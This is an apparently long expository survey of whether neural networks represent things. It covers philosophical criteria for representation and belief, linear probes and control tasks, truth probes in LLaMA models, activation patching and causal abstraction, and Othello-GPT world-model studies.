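The first criterion concerns the whole pattern because a single activation vector does not vary, and so cannot correlate with anything. To test the second, a researcher would remove the information about Z from the activations, leave everything else in them unchanged, and see whether the outputs got worse. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, but she says engineers could treat them as roughly that. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats them this way in a study of how to explain networks by their inner workings.

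Yetman proposes four conditions. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

- **Information:** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability:** S can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behaviour.
- **Role:** R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour, meaning that it is a cause within the mechanism that produces it.

He claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether each is necessary. A map of Toronto that you could only use to soak up spilled milk would fail the second condition, because you could not exploit its information about the streets.

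Baker and colleagues draw finer distinctions, between information that is useful, usable and actually used. Signals from the retina contain useful information about which object is in view, but not in a usable format, because the brain has to process them further before it can easily tell objects apart. A rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in a usable format, although the texture is useless for finding food. A state may also be useful and usable without the system ever using it. Baker and colleagues do not say which of these are representations, because different research projects need different concepts, and they admit that they might not all agree on one definition. But if the question is whether a machine works out its answers using states that stand for things, only states it actually uses can count, because the others play no part in producing the answer.

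### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Dretske thought that nothing could have meaning unless it could be mistaken. Harding's more practical reason for her third criterion is that engineers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. If BERT's activations mark "waltzes" as a verb, its later layers will treat it as one, which would explain why BERT rejects the sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a network almost perfectly carries out a procedure that checks whether two inputs are the same, but treats one pair of different inputs as identical. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents them as the same, and that this helps explain its wrong output.

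Yetman leaves this criterion out because he thinks success and failure also depend on how a system uses its representations. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is accurate only about the highways. He adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, since nobody can know something that isn't true.

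The two drivers show that someone can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. Harding allows for this when she says that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse. The highway map is also an odd counterexample to her criterion, because it misrepresents most of the city. The point about knowledge is not decisive either, because the same kind of brain state could occur in someone who was mistaken, even if we may refuse to call it "knowledge" in that case.

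In practice, the disagreement may change few verdicts. Suppose a translation program uses the state that matches the input's language 90 per cent of the time. If the state represents the language, it misrepresents the language the other 10 per cent of the time. The best of the three carry units is never wrong in normal operation, but error is still possible in principle. An experimenter could force the unit on while a network that used it was adding 36 and 41. If the network answered 87 instead of 77, the unit would have misrepresented the sum as having a carry.

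### One task or many

Harding's criteria establish only what a system represents while it performs a particular task. Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. Having a map of Toronto helps explain how you get between any two places in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. He therefore ties representation to feature-related behaviour in general, rather than to one task.

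Harding specifies a task partly so that researchers can study what a model's states do without first settling whether those states mean anything apart from human interpretation. It is hard to say which task a language model's states are for, because developers train the model in several stages with different aims.

Some dependence on the task is unavoidable, because mutual information depends on which inputs occur. Across all pairs of last digits, the unit that detects whether the first number's last digit is 5 or more provides 0.19 bits of information about the carry. But if the second number always ends in 5, there is a carry exactly when the first number's last digit is 5 or more, so the same unit provides 1 bit and matches the carry every time. A researcher who tested only these sums would think that the network had a perfect indicator of the carry.

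Shortcuts raise the same difficulty. BERT relied on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Yetman asks whether it represented that rule. Its behaviour is robust on the usual test sets, so it may satisfy his conditions there, but it is not robust on sentences chosen to defeat the rule. Yetman concludes that the answer depends on what we are trying to explain. For example, to find out why Saul is so good at making friends, we would not test him on jellyfish. This answer is reasonable, but it brings back much of the task-relativity he criticises in Harding.

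The feature that a state tracks is different from the rule that the system follows. A state that registers shared words might satisfy all of Yetman's conditions for representing word overlap, even on the difficult sentences, because BERT's answers still depend on overlap there. It would fail them only as a representation of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT does not have to represent the rule it follows, just as Maha could take every right turn without having a rule in mind.

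A network that memorises can also have representations by some of these standards. The unit that responds only to the string "36 + 48 =" could pass Dretske's test. It seems to meet Harding's criteria too, since the network uses it to answer 84 and it would misrepresent the input if anything else activated it. Yetman's demand for robustness might exclude it, since an extra space could stop the unit from responding. Either way, showing that a network uses a representation does not show that it works out its answers. To work them out, the network needs states that represent intermediate results, such as the carry.

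### How much of the content comes from us

A state usually correlates with many things, so a theory of content has to say which of them the state represents. Dretske's account faced this difficulty in the case of the bird that avoids both monarchs and viceroys. Landau and Keren attribute the general puzzle to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If a horse in bad light activates the state that dogs normally activate, the state might represent "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case activating it was not a mistake.

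Rupert answers this as a statistician might. Suppose a unit in someone's brain normally tracks her acquaintance John, and one day she says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. A theory that the unit represents "John or Tom" fits everything that has happened so far. But Rupert expects it to predict new behaviour badly, just as a curve drawn through every point in a small set of data usually misses the next one. This is a good reason to prefer the simpler content, "John", when mistakes are rare, but it helps less when two features nearly always occur together.

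Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to criticise the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues found that as models improve, they increasingly treat the same inputs as similar, even when their designs or kinds of data differ. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren reply that even if two models sort their inputs in the same way, this doesn't settle what either model's states represent. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that much of the agreement between models disappeared after correcting for this.

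Egan doubts that any natural relation between a state and the world will pick out exactly one content. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies, and she thinks it is rather pointless to ask whether its visual state represents flies, food or small dark things. She distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. A state's mathematical content is the number or other mathematical object it stands for in the function the device computes. Its cognitive content is something like an edge or the position of a hand, which theorists assign to show how computing that function helps an organism see or grasp objects.

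One of Egan's examples is a filter in Marr's theory of vision that calculates how quickly brightness changes across an image. The filter would compute the same function if it were part of an ear. Egan also imagines a visual device that detects the edges of objects on Earth, and an exact copy that detects shadows on a planet where light behaves differently. Anyone writing a textbook for both planets would have to say that the device represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. In her story, the book sells badly because readers on each planet want to know how they see the things around them. Egan concludes that cognitive content is an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematical theory to what we wanted to explain but is not part of the theory.

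The carry unit, which computes whether two digits add up to 10 or more, can illustrate this too. We say that it represents a carry in an adding machine, but an identical unit could represent a losing hand in a card game where a hand worth 10 or more loses. For Egan, error in cognitive content also depends on the task. If a shadow in dim light sets off the edge detector, the detector computes the same function as always, and we call the result a misrepresentation because computing that function was not enough to see correctly that time.

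This does not mean we can assign whatever content we like. Egan insists that a state has its cognitive content only if the device uses the state in ways that help with the task. She also rejects Noam Chomsky's suggestion that representations in cognitive science need not be representations of anything, because too many states would then count as representations, which is close to Ramsey's complaint. Our interests may decide whether we say "edge" or "sharp change in brightness", but they don't decide whether a state changes when edges appear, or whether the system's behaviour depends on that state. If Egan is right, these two questions have answers even though some disputes about exactly what a network represents may not.

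### When a representation is a belief

A state that represents the carry is not thereby a belief. Harding limits her criteria to representations in a system's parts, and sets aside those we attribute to a whole person. Herrmann and Levinstein propose stricter conditions for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The feature that matters here is truth, so they are looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable. They give four standards:

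- **Accuracy:** the state should generally match the truth on subjects that the model is in a position to know about.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts on related sentences should fit together. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1.
- **Uniformity:** it should mark truth in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
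- **Use:** the model should rely on it, in the way suited to a belief, when producing text.

Accuracy is not enough, because a state might track something that goes along with truth in the tested sentences, such as how often people write those sentences. Coherence is also too weak a test. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a model to be roughly coherent, and a state that marked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly coherent without being a belief about London. Uniformity helps because a state that marks truth in the same way everywhere would let researchers infer a model's beliefs on subjects they had not tested. Uniformity comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle.

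People would not meet these standards perfectly either, since most of us have some contradictory beliefs. A model could therefore fall short of full coherence and still have beliefs. Yetman accepts that accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be reasonable conditions on belief, but not on representation in general. He would make the use condition more precise by requiring, as he does for other representations, that the state play a mechanistic role in robust behaviour.

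Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. One might hold that believing it will rain is just being ready to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic and say "yes" when someone asks. On such an account, a language model could have beliefs even if a search found no uniform marker of truth in it. Block's table of conversations would talk like someone with beliefs for an hour, but it has no internal state that marks anything as true. It would therefore have beliefs on this kind of account but not on one that requires internal representations.

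## Probes and interventions: testing the criteria in a network

Researchers mostly use two methods to look for a marker of truth, or any other representation, in a language model. The first is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a feature from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, that is evidence that the network has information about the feature. The second is to intervene by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as it should if the state has the content they suppose. A successful intervention is evidence that the network uses the information.

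### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a translation program carries information about the language of its input. She collects many sentences, labels each one English or French, runs them through the program and records the layer's activations. The probe receives only these activations, not the sentences, and has to produce the right label. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, much as a unit in a network does:

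p = σ(w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wn × hn + b)

The h's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so that p can be read as the probability that the sentence is French. Training adjusts the probe's weights to bring p closer to the label, while the translation program's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

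High accuracy on these sentences shows that the layer carries information about the language. The probe may miss some of the information in the layer's activations.

A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. If exactly one of two units in a layer is active for French, and both or neither are active for English, no weighted sum of the units separates the two languages. A linear probe would fail, although a probe with one more layer could succeed.

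Powerful probes cause a different problem. An early layer may preserve almost everything about the input, so a powerful enough probe could compute the feature itself. In the extreme case, a probe trained on the raw text could learn to tell English from French, which would reveal nothing about the translation program. A linear probe does roughly what a single unit in the next layer could do, so its success suggests that the program could extract the information too. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult might also succeed where the child fails. He therefore recommends trying several probes and giving more weight to the simple ones that succeed.

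### Probes that memorise

A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much probes memorise when applied to ELMo, an early language model that computes a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. The probes had to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb.

Hewitt and Liang then gave the probes a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always count as a preposition, for example. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The control task in effect measures how good a lookup table the probe can become. These are the percentages of correct labels:

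| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One extra layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One extra layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The extra layer of 1,000 units raised the score on the real task by a tenth of a point and the score on the control task by more than twenty points. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores "selectivity" and recommend probes with high selectivity.

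Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than from its second (96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because its activations make individual words easier to identify.

This also means that the score on a control task depends on the network's activations as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a network with random weights, accuracy dropped substantially. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because they remove its ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible model for the task is a pure memoriser.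 Selectivity is therefore better as a warning about overpowered probes than as a measure of how much grammar a network has learned.

### Looking for a marker of truth

A probe that memorises nothing may still pick up the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann found a clear case in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) when they rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that was supposed to detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true.

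The data were true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Levinstein and Herrmann added a set about capitals and ran all the statements through LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. They recorded activations at the end of each statement, because in such a model the activations at earlier words cannot reflect the words that follow. Their probes were nonlinear, with four layers. They trained each probe on every subject except one, tested it on the subject left out, and kept the best of ten probes.

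Accuracy ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, depending on the subject and on which of three layers they probed. The highest scores were for capitals, which overlap heavily with the statements about cities. For the other subjects, the best score was 88 per cent.

They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. These are the percentages for scientific facts:

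| Layer probed | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

The further training included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. It helped, but the probes remained far worse on the negations than on the originals. The pattern was similar for statements about companies, where accuracy fell from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent, then rose to 57–63 per cent.

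A probe that tracked truth would score around 82 per cent on the negated facts, about the same as on the originals, while one that ignored the word "not" would score around 18 per cent, because negating a statement reverses its truth. The actual scores of 37 to 41 per cent are below 50 per cent, which suggests that the probes partly tracked whether each statement would have been true without the "not".

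Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the original statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* lists candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". Better training data would rule out the first, but the second is harder to exclude. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and people mostly agree about those. They could not use a statement such as "France is hexagonal", because it is unclear whether it counts as true.

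Yetman replies that a probe that finds a neighbouring feature still finds information about the original one. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses their activity as information about objects. Similarly, activations that most directly track "true and contains no negation" also reduce uncertainty about whether a statement is true.

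This reply is correct about information, which is only one of the criteria for representation. To call the state a representation of truth, one would also have to show that the network uses it as a sign of truth and not of something else.

The failure may also have had more to do with the model than with the probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes did no better than chance on any subject with Llama-2-7B, but they beat chance on four subjects with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes can detect this representation when it exists. The trend is encouraging, though a probe can beat chance and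 still misclassify many statements.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether their probes could have created the marker. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones and retrained the probes on statements about animals. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights, so whatever they detected in the trained model came from its training.

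A probe meant to detect truth might also be detecting likelihood. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested this by training probes to detect likely text. These probes were good at telling true statements from false ones in some sets, including Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth were closely correlated, but did worse than chance on some sets where likely statements tended to be false. Training truth probes on statements together with their opposites made them transfer better to other subjects. With larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers were over 95 per cent accurate on the translations. A feature that works for both number comparisons and translations is a much better candidate for truth than one that works for a single subject.

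More recent results are mixed. *Truth is Universal*, which responds to Levinstein and Herrmann's finding about negation, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. But *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's transfer poorly to sentences written by language models, which are the ones that matter for checking a chatbot. Results also depend on the layer. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain text at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B ranked true statements above false ones 92 per cent of the time when they were given in chat format. Probes at layers 24 to 30 did no better than chance. The same paper warns that such probes may still track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

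### Swapping one state for another

None of these probes shows what a model does with the information. One way to find out is to delete the information, as in Harding's test. In Yetman's example, deleting a state that carries information about parts of speech should make a model worse at grammar. If it only makes the model confuse dogs with horses, the state has some other role.

Replacing a state is a stronger test than deleting it, because the researcher must predict a particular new answer and not just a worse one. The procedure has four steps:

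1. Run the network on input A and note the output.
2. Run it on input B and record the state that supposedly represents the feature.
3. Run it on A again, but put in the recorded state from B at the right point and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Check whether the output is the one that the supposed content predicts.

This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention when the prediction comes from an algorithm the network might be running. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls input A the base and input B the source.

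Such a test can show how a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have stored "Austin" as the answer to the whole question, or it may first find the state, Texas, and then its capital. If some internal activity represents Texas, replacing it with the corresponding activity from a question about Oakland should make the model answer "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contains "Dallas". Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports such a result for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

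The network might also answer "Sacramento" if the copied internal state contained the answer to the Oakland question rather than the intermediate step. A researcher could test this by copying the same internal state into a question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the internal state represents California, the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles", which is not the right answer to either of the original questions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) says that earlier research has found circuits, or groups of connected parts, that support multi-step symbolic reasoning.

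### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to carry out a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues developed the version that researchers mostly use for neural networks. In one of their test problems, a network receives two pairs of objects and should output "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

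A natural algorithm for this has three variables. L says whether the left pair matches, R says whether the right pair matches, and the output O says whether L and R are the same. Take P, P, Q, R as the base and P, Q, R, R as the source:

| Run | L: left pair matches | R: right pair matches | O: output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | yes | no | no |
| Source | no | yes | no |
| Base with L from the source | no | no | yes |

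Both inputs normally produce "no", but under the algorithm, the swap should produce "yes". The output would stay "no" if the copied state held the final answer, or if the rest of the network ignored the state. A "yes" is therefore good evidence that the state stands for L, especially if many other swaps also turn out as predicted.

In general, let H be the state of the network that corresponds to a variable V in the algorithm. Researchers compare the two for a base a and a source b:

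Network(a, with H taken from b) = Algorithm(a, with V taken from b)

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this holds for all permitted swaps, including those that change several variables at once. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps for which it holds.

A lookup table could satisfy Cummins's equation for adding machines because the equation did not cover inner states. Causal abstraction also covers inner states, so a table that pairs each set of four objects with "yes" or "no" would not satisfy it, because the table has no separate state for L that a researcher could swap.

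*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement after interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction adds this information by dividing the network's units into separate blocks, one for each variable plus one for any leftover units.

Networks rarely divide so neatly, because one unit can contribute to several features and one feature can involve many units. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for another way to describe the activations. Suppose the sum of two units represents L and their difference represents something else. The units are at 3 and 1 in the base run and at 1 and 5 in the source run, so the sums are 4 and 6. To swap only L, a researcher gives the base the source's sum of 6 but keeps the base's difference of 2, which sets the units to 4 and 2. In practice, a training program searches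 for the combinations of units that make the swaps work best.

### How interventions mislead

The units in this example end up at 4 and 2, a combination that occurred in neither of the original runs. Perhaps no input would ever produce it. If so, the network's behaviour might show what it does in an unnatural condition rather than how it normally works.

This is a bigger problem when researchers force a state to an extreme value. Yetman describes an experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, another public Anthropic model. They trained a second network to break the model's activations into recognisable features, and found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and identified itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for brain sciences changed its choice of the most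 interesting science from physics to neuroscience. These effects closely fit the features' supposed contents. But holding a feature at ten times its original value shows what it can do, and is weaker evidence of what it does in an ordinary conversation. Swaps between ordinary inputs are safer in this respect, because each piece comes from a real run even if the combination is new.

Sometimes an intervention changes nothing because other parts of the network do the same job. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same time. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, even though both were burning it down. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that this is common in language models, where parallel mechanisms can reinforce, replace or compensate for one another.

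Yetman points out that researchers can rerun a model on the same input as often as they like, removing a different cause each time. But removing one at a time is not enough. If the answer stays the same when either of two parts is removed, each may make up for the loss of the other, or neither may matter. Researchers would have to remove both to tell these cases apart. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to test, and parts may also make up for one another in larger groups.

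An intervention can also change more than the researcher intended. The same activations may carry information about several features, so deleting one feature could damage another. Harding's control condition therefore requires that probes for the other features give roughly the same results after the intervention as before. This can only detect damage to features for which someone has trained a probe.

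The opposite danger is an intervention that works for the wrong reason. Imagine two units in a network that is supposed to represent L. The first is 1 when the left pair matches and −1 when it doesn't, but nothing later in the network responds to it. The second strongly affects the output, but in normal operation it is always 0. So neither unit passes on any information about L.

Now a researcher replaces the base's sum of the two units with the source's sum and keeps the base's difference. The units are −1 and 0 in the base, and 1 and 0 in the source. The swap gives the base a sum of 1 and a difference of −1, which sets its units to 0 and 1. The second unit is now active, so the output may change exactly as it would if the network used L. The intervention has activated a path that the network never uses on its own. Makelov and colleagues warned of such "interpretability illusions" in 2024,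 though other researchers have disputed how serious they are.

### When the mapping does the work

The search for the right combination of units can be too powerful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, if researchers may map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables in any reversible way. The proof covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally use.

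It makes five assumptions:

- There are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, as is the case for written text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its parts to follow the same order as the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

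The second assumption means that every layer contains all the information about the input, so a complicated enough mapping can calculate L from it even if the network never does. The third means that the mapping can turn the result of a swap into a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping then does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce the right output from the state it is given.

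Sutter and colleagues also showed that a training program can find such mappings in practice. They first tested a small network that solved the problem of the two pairs more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear mappings, the three-variable algorithm matched the network well in early layers and much less well in the third. With more flexible, non-linear mappings, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network represented L. The most flexible mappings also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

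Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an inner variable for the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose between them. Only the two largest models learned the task. But non-linear mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when none of the models could do the task.

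A score of 100 per cent with an unrestricted mapping is therefore no evidence that a network runs the algorithm. The simplest remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not perform a complicated calculation on them. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, and came close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, so only the linear result is evidence about what the model learned.

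But linear mappings would miss anything a network represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. It adds that, as of 2025, nobody had found a non-linear state in a pretrained large language model that served as a variable in an algorithm. It is therefore reasonable to assume that language models store information linearly, but a swap experiment that relies on this assumption cannot also prove it.

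Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with powerful probes, and the partial remedies are similar. They can run a control task to see how much a mapping can memorise, or report how accuracy changes as mappings become more complex. They can also try the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. Bao and colleagues' simple probes failed to read such a network, while Sutter and colleagues' mappings matched one perfectly.

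Testing a mapping on new inputs should help as well. The proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues' mappings did well on new examples, but these were of the same kind as the training examples. A harder test would be to train a mapping on one kind of sentence, then try it unchanged on sentences with a different structure, much as Levinstein and Herrmann tried their probes on negations.

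## Board games and maps: is there a model of the situation inside?

Probes and interventions are easiest to judge when researchers know exactly what a network should represent. Board games are useful for this because the rules determine the correct position after every move. The question is whether a network trained only on moves has a world model, meaning internal states that mirror the structure of a situation and change as it changes. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) use a similar working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data.

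In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves. The models learned to predict legal moves accurately and seemed to keep track of the board, but the researchers did not look inside them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked inside a model trained on a simpler game, Othello.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

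A list of moves therefore shows where each disc went, but not what colour it is now. If Black opens at C5 (row C, column 5), this traps the white disc at D5 and turns it black. If White replies at C6, the disc turns white again, so it has changed colour twice even though D5 appears in neither move.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each playable square was a token, and the network learned to predict the next token in a game. Nobody told it the rules, or that there was a board, or that C5 and C6 are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with less than 7 per cent for an untrained copy.

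To check whether the network had memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opens at C5. Black has four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The copy still predicted legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on games it had never seen, which rules out retrieval of whole games. Some positions may have been familiar, since different moves can lead to the same board. But the network received only lists of moves, so to benefit from a familiar position it would first have had to work out that two different lists led there.

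### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, not much better than their error rate of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network and over 25 per cent on the random one.

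Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, raise the usual worry about powerful probes, that the probe itself might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from the moves. It is somewhat reassuring that the same kind of probe failed on the random network, even though that network also preserves information about the moves.

Changing the activations gives better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the network used the board encoded in its activations, it should then predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions measured against the altered boards. On another 1,000 boards that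 no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06. Those boards never appeared in training, so the network could not have memorised what to play on them.

The researchers had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers also used unaltered information about the earlier moves. In one case, the disc reverted to its old colour in the next layer. Changing a network's internal states this way can give misleading results, but an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce almost exactly the right set of moves for each altered board.

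In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed. The network marks discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and no weighted sum can compute this either-or. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors per position.

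This largely answers the worry that the probe, rather than the model, worked out the board, since a linear probe is too simple to apply the rules of Othello. The probe might still score well by reading only where each player had moved, because many discs keep their first colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by working out what the board would look like if discs never changed colour. A linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between the score possible from this simpler board and a perfect score, so the activations also contain most of the information about captures.

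Other networks give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, researchers have also read the board from the internal representations of chess-playing models and changed the models' next moves by editing that representation. Chess is a harder test, because a full description of a position includes facts that can't be seen on the board, such as whether a player may still castle. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether networks can reconstruct the exact position, including these facts. It uses random legal play as a strict test, since familiar patterns from ordinary games help less there.

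### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the network works out the state of the board by combining many rules, each concerned with a small part of the board.

One of these rules applies when someone has played at A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The network then shifts towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and in those cases the network needs more layers to compute the correct board.

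The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move to some square legal. In three of the later layers, individual units detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such a unit usually changed the move's probability only slightly, by 1.5 percentage points on average in the middle layers. Other units responded to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game. The best guess in the report is that the network has only a "bag of independent heuristics", though the report does not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside them.

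Nanda and colleagues found another sign of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its full internal board became correct. Most empty squares are legal moves near the end, so a cruder check may be enough. But the network still used its internal board in late positions, because editing that board changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for the original predictions.

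Some readers of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* replied that local rules may be what an algorithm looks like inside a transformer. A person would update the board up to 60 times in succession, but this network has only eight layers and can't feed a finished board back into the layers that compute the next one, so it has to make many checks at once. One reader compared the network to an adder that finds all the digits of a sum in parallel. Such a circuit can add even though each gate does something trivial and no part of it looks like carrying from one digit to the next.

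That reader suggested checking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, which seems a good test. If the rules for different squares are shifted copies of the rule about trapping discs, the network is applying that rule in parallel. If each square has its own collection of exceptions, the network is closer to a table of patterns. Even then, it would not be retrieving whole answers, because it combines the same local checks in games that were not in its training data.

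### Reaching the same place by different routes

The proportion of a network's moves that are legal can be a poor guide to whether it tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that always rates all seven columns equally likely has no information about the board, yet it suggests a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns fill up only near the end.

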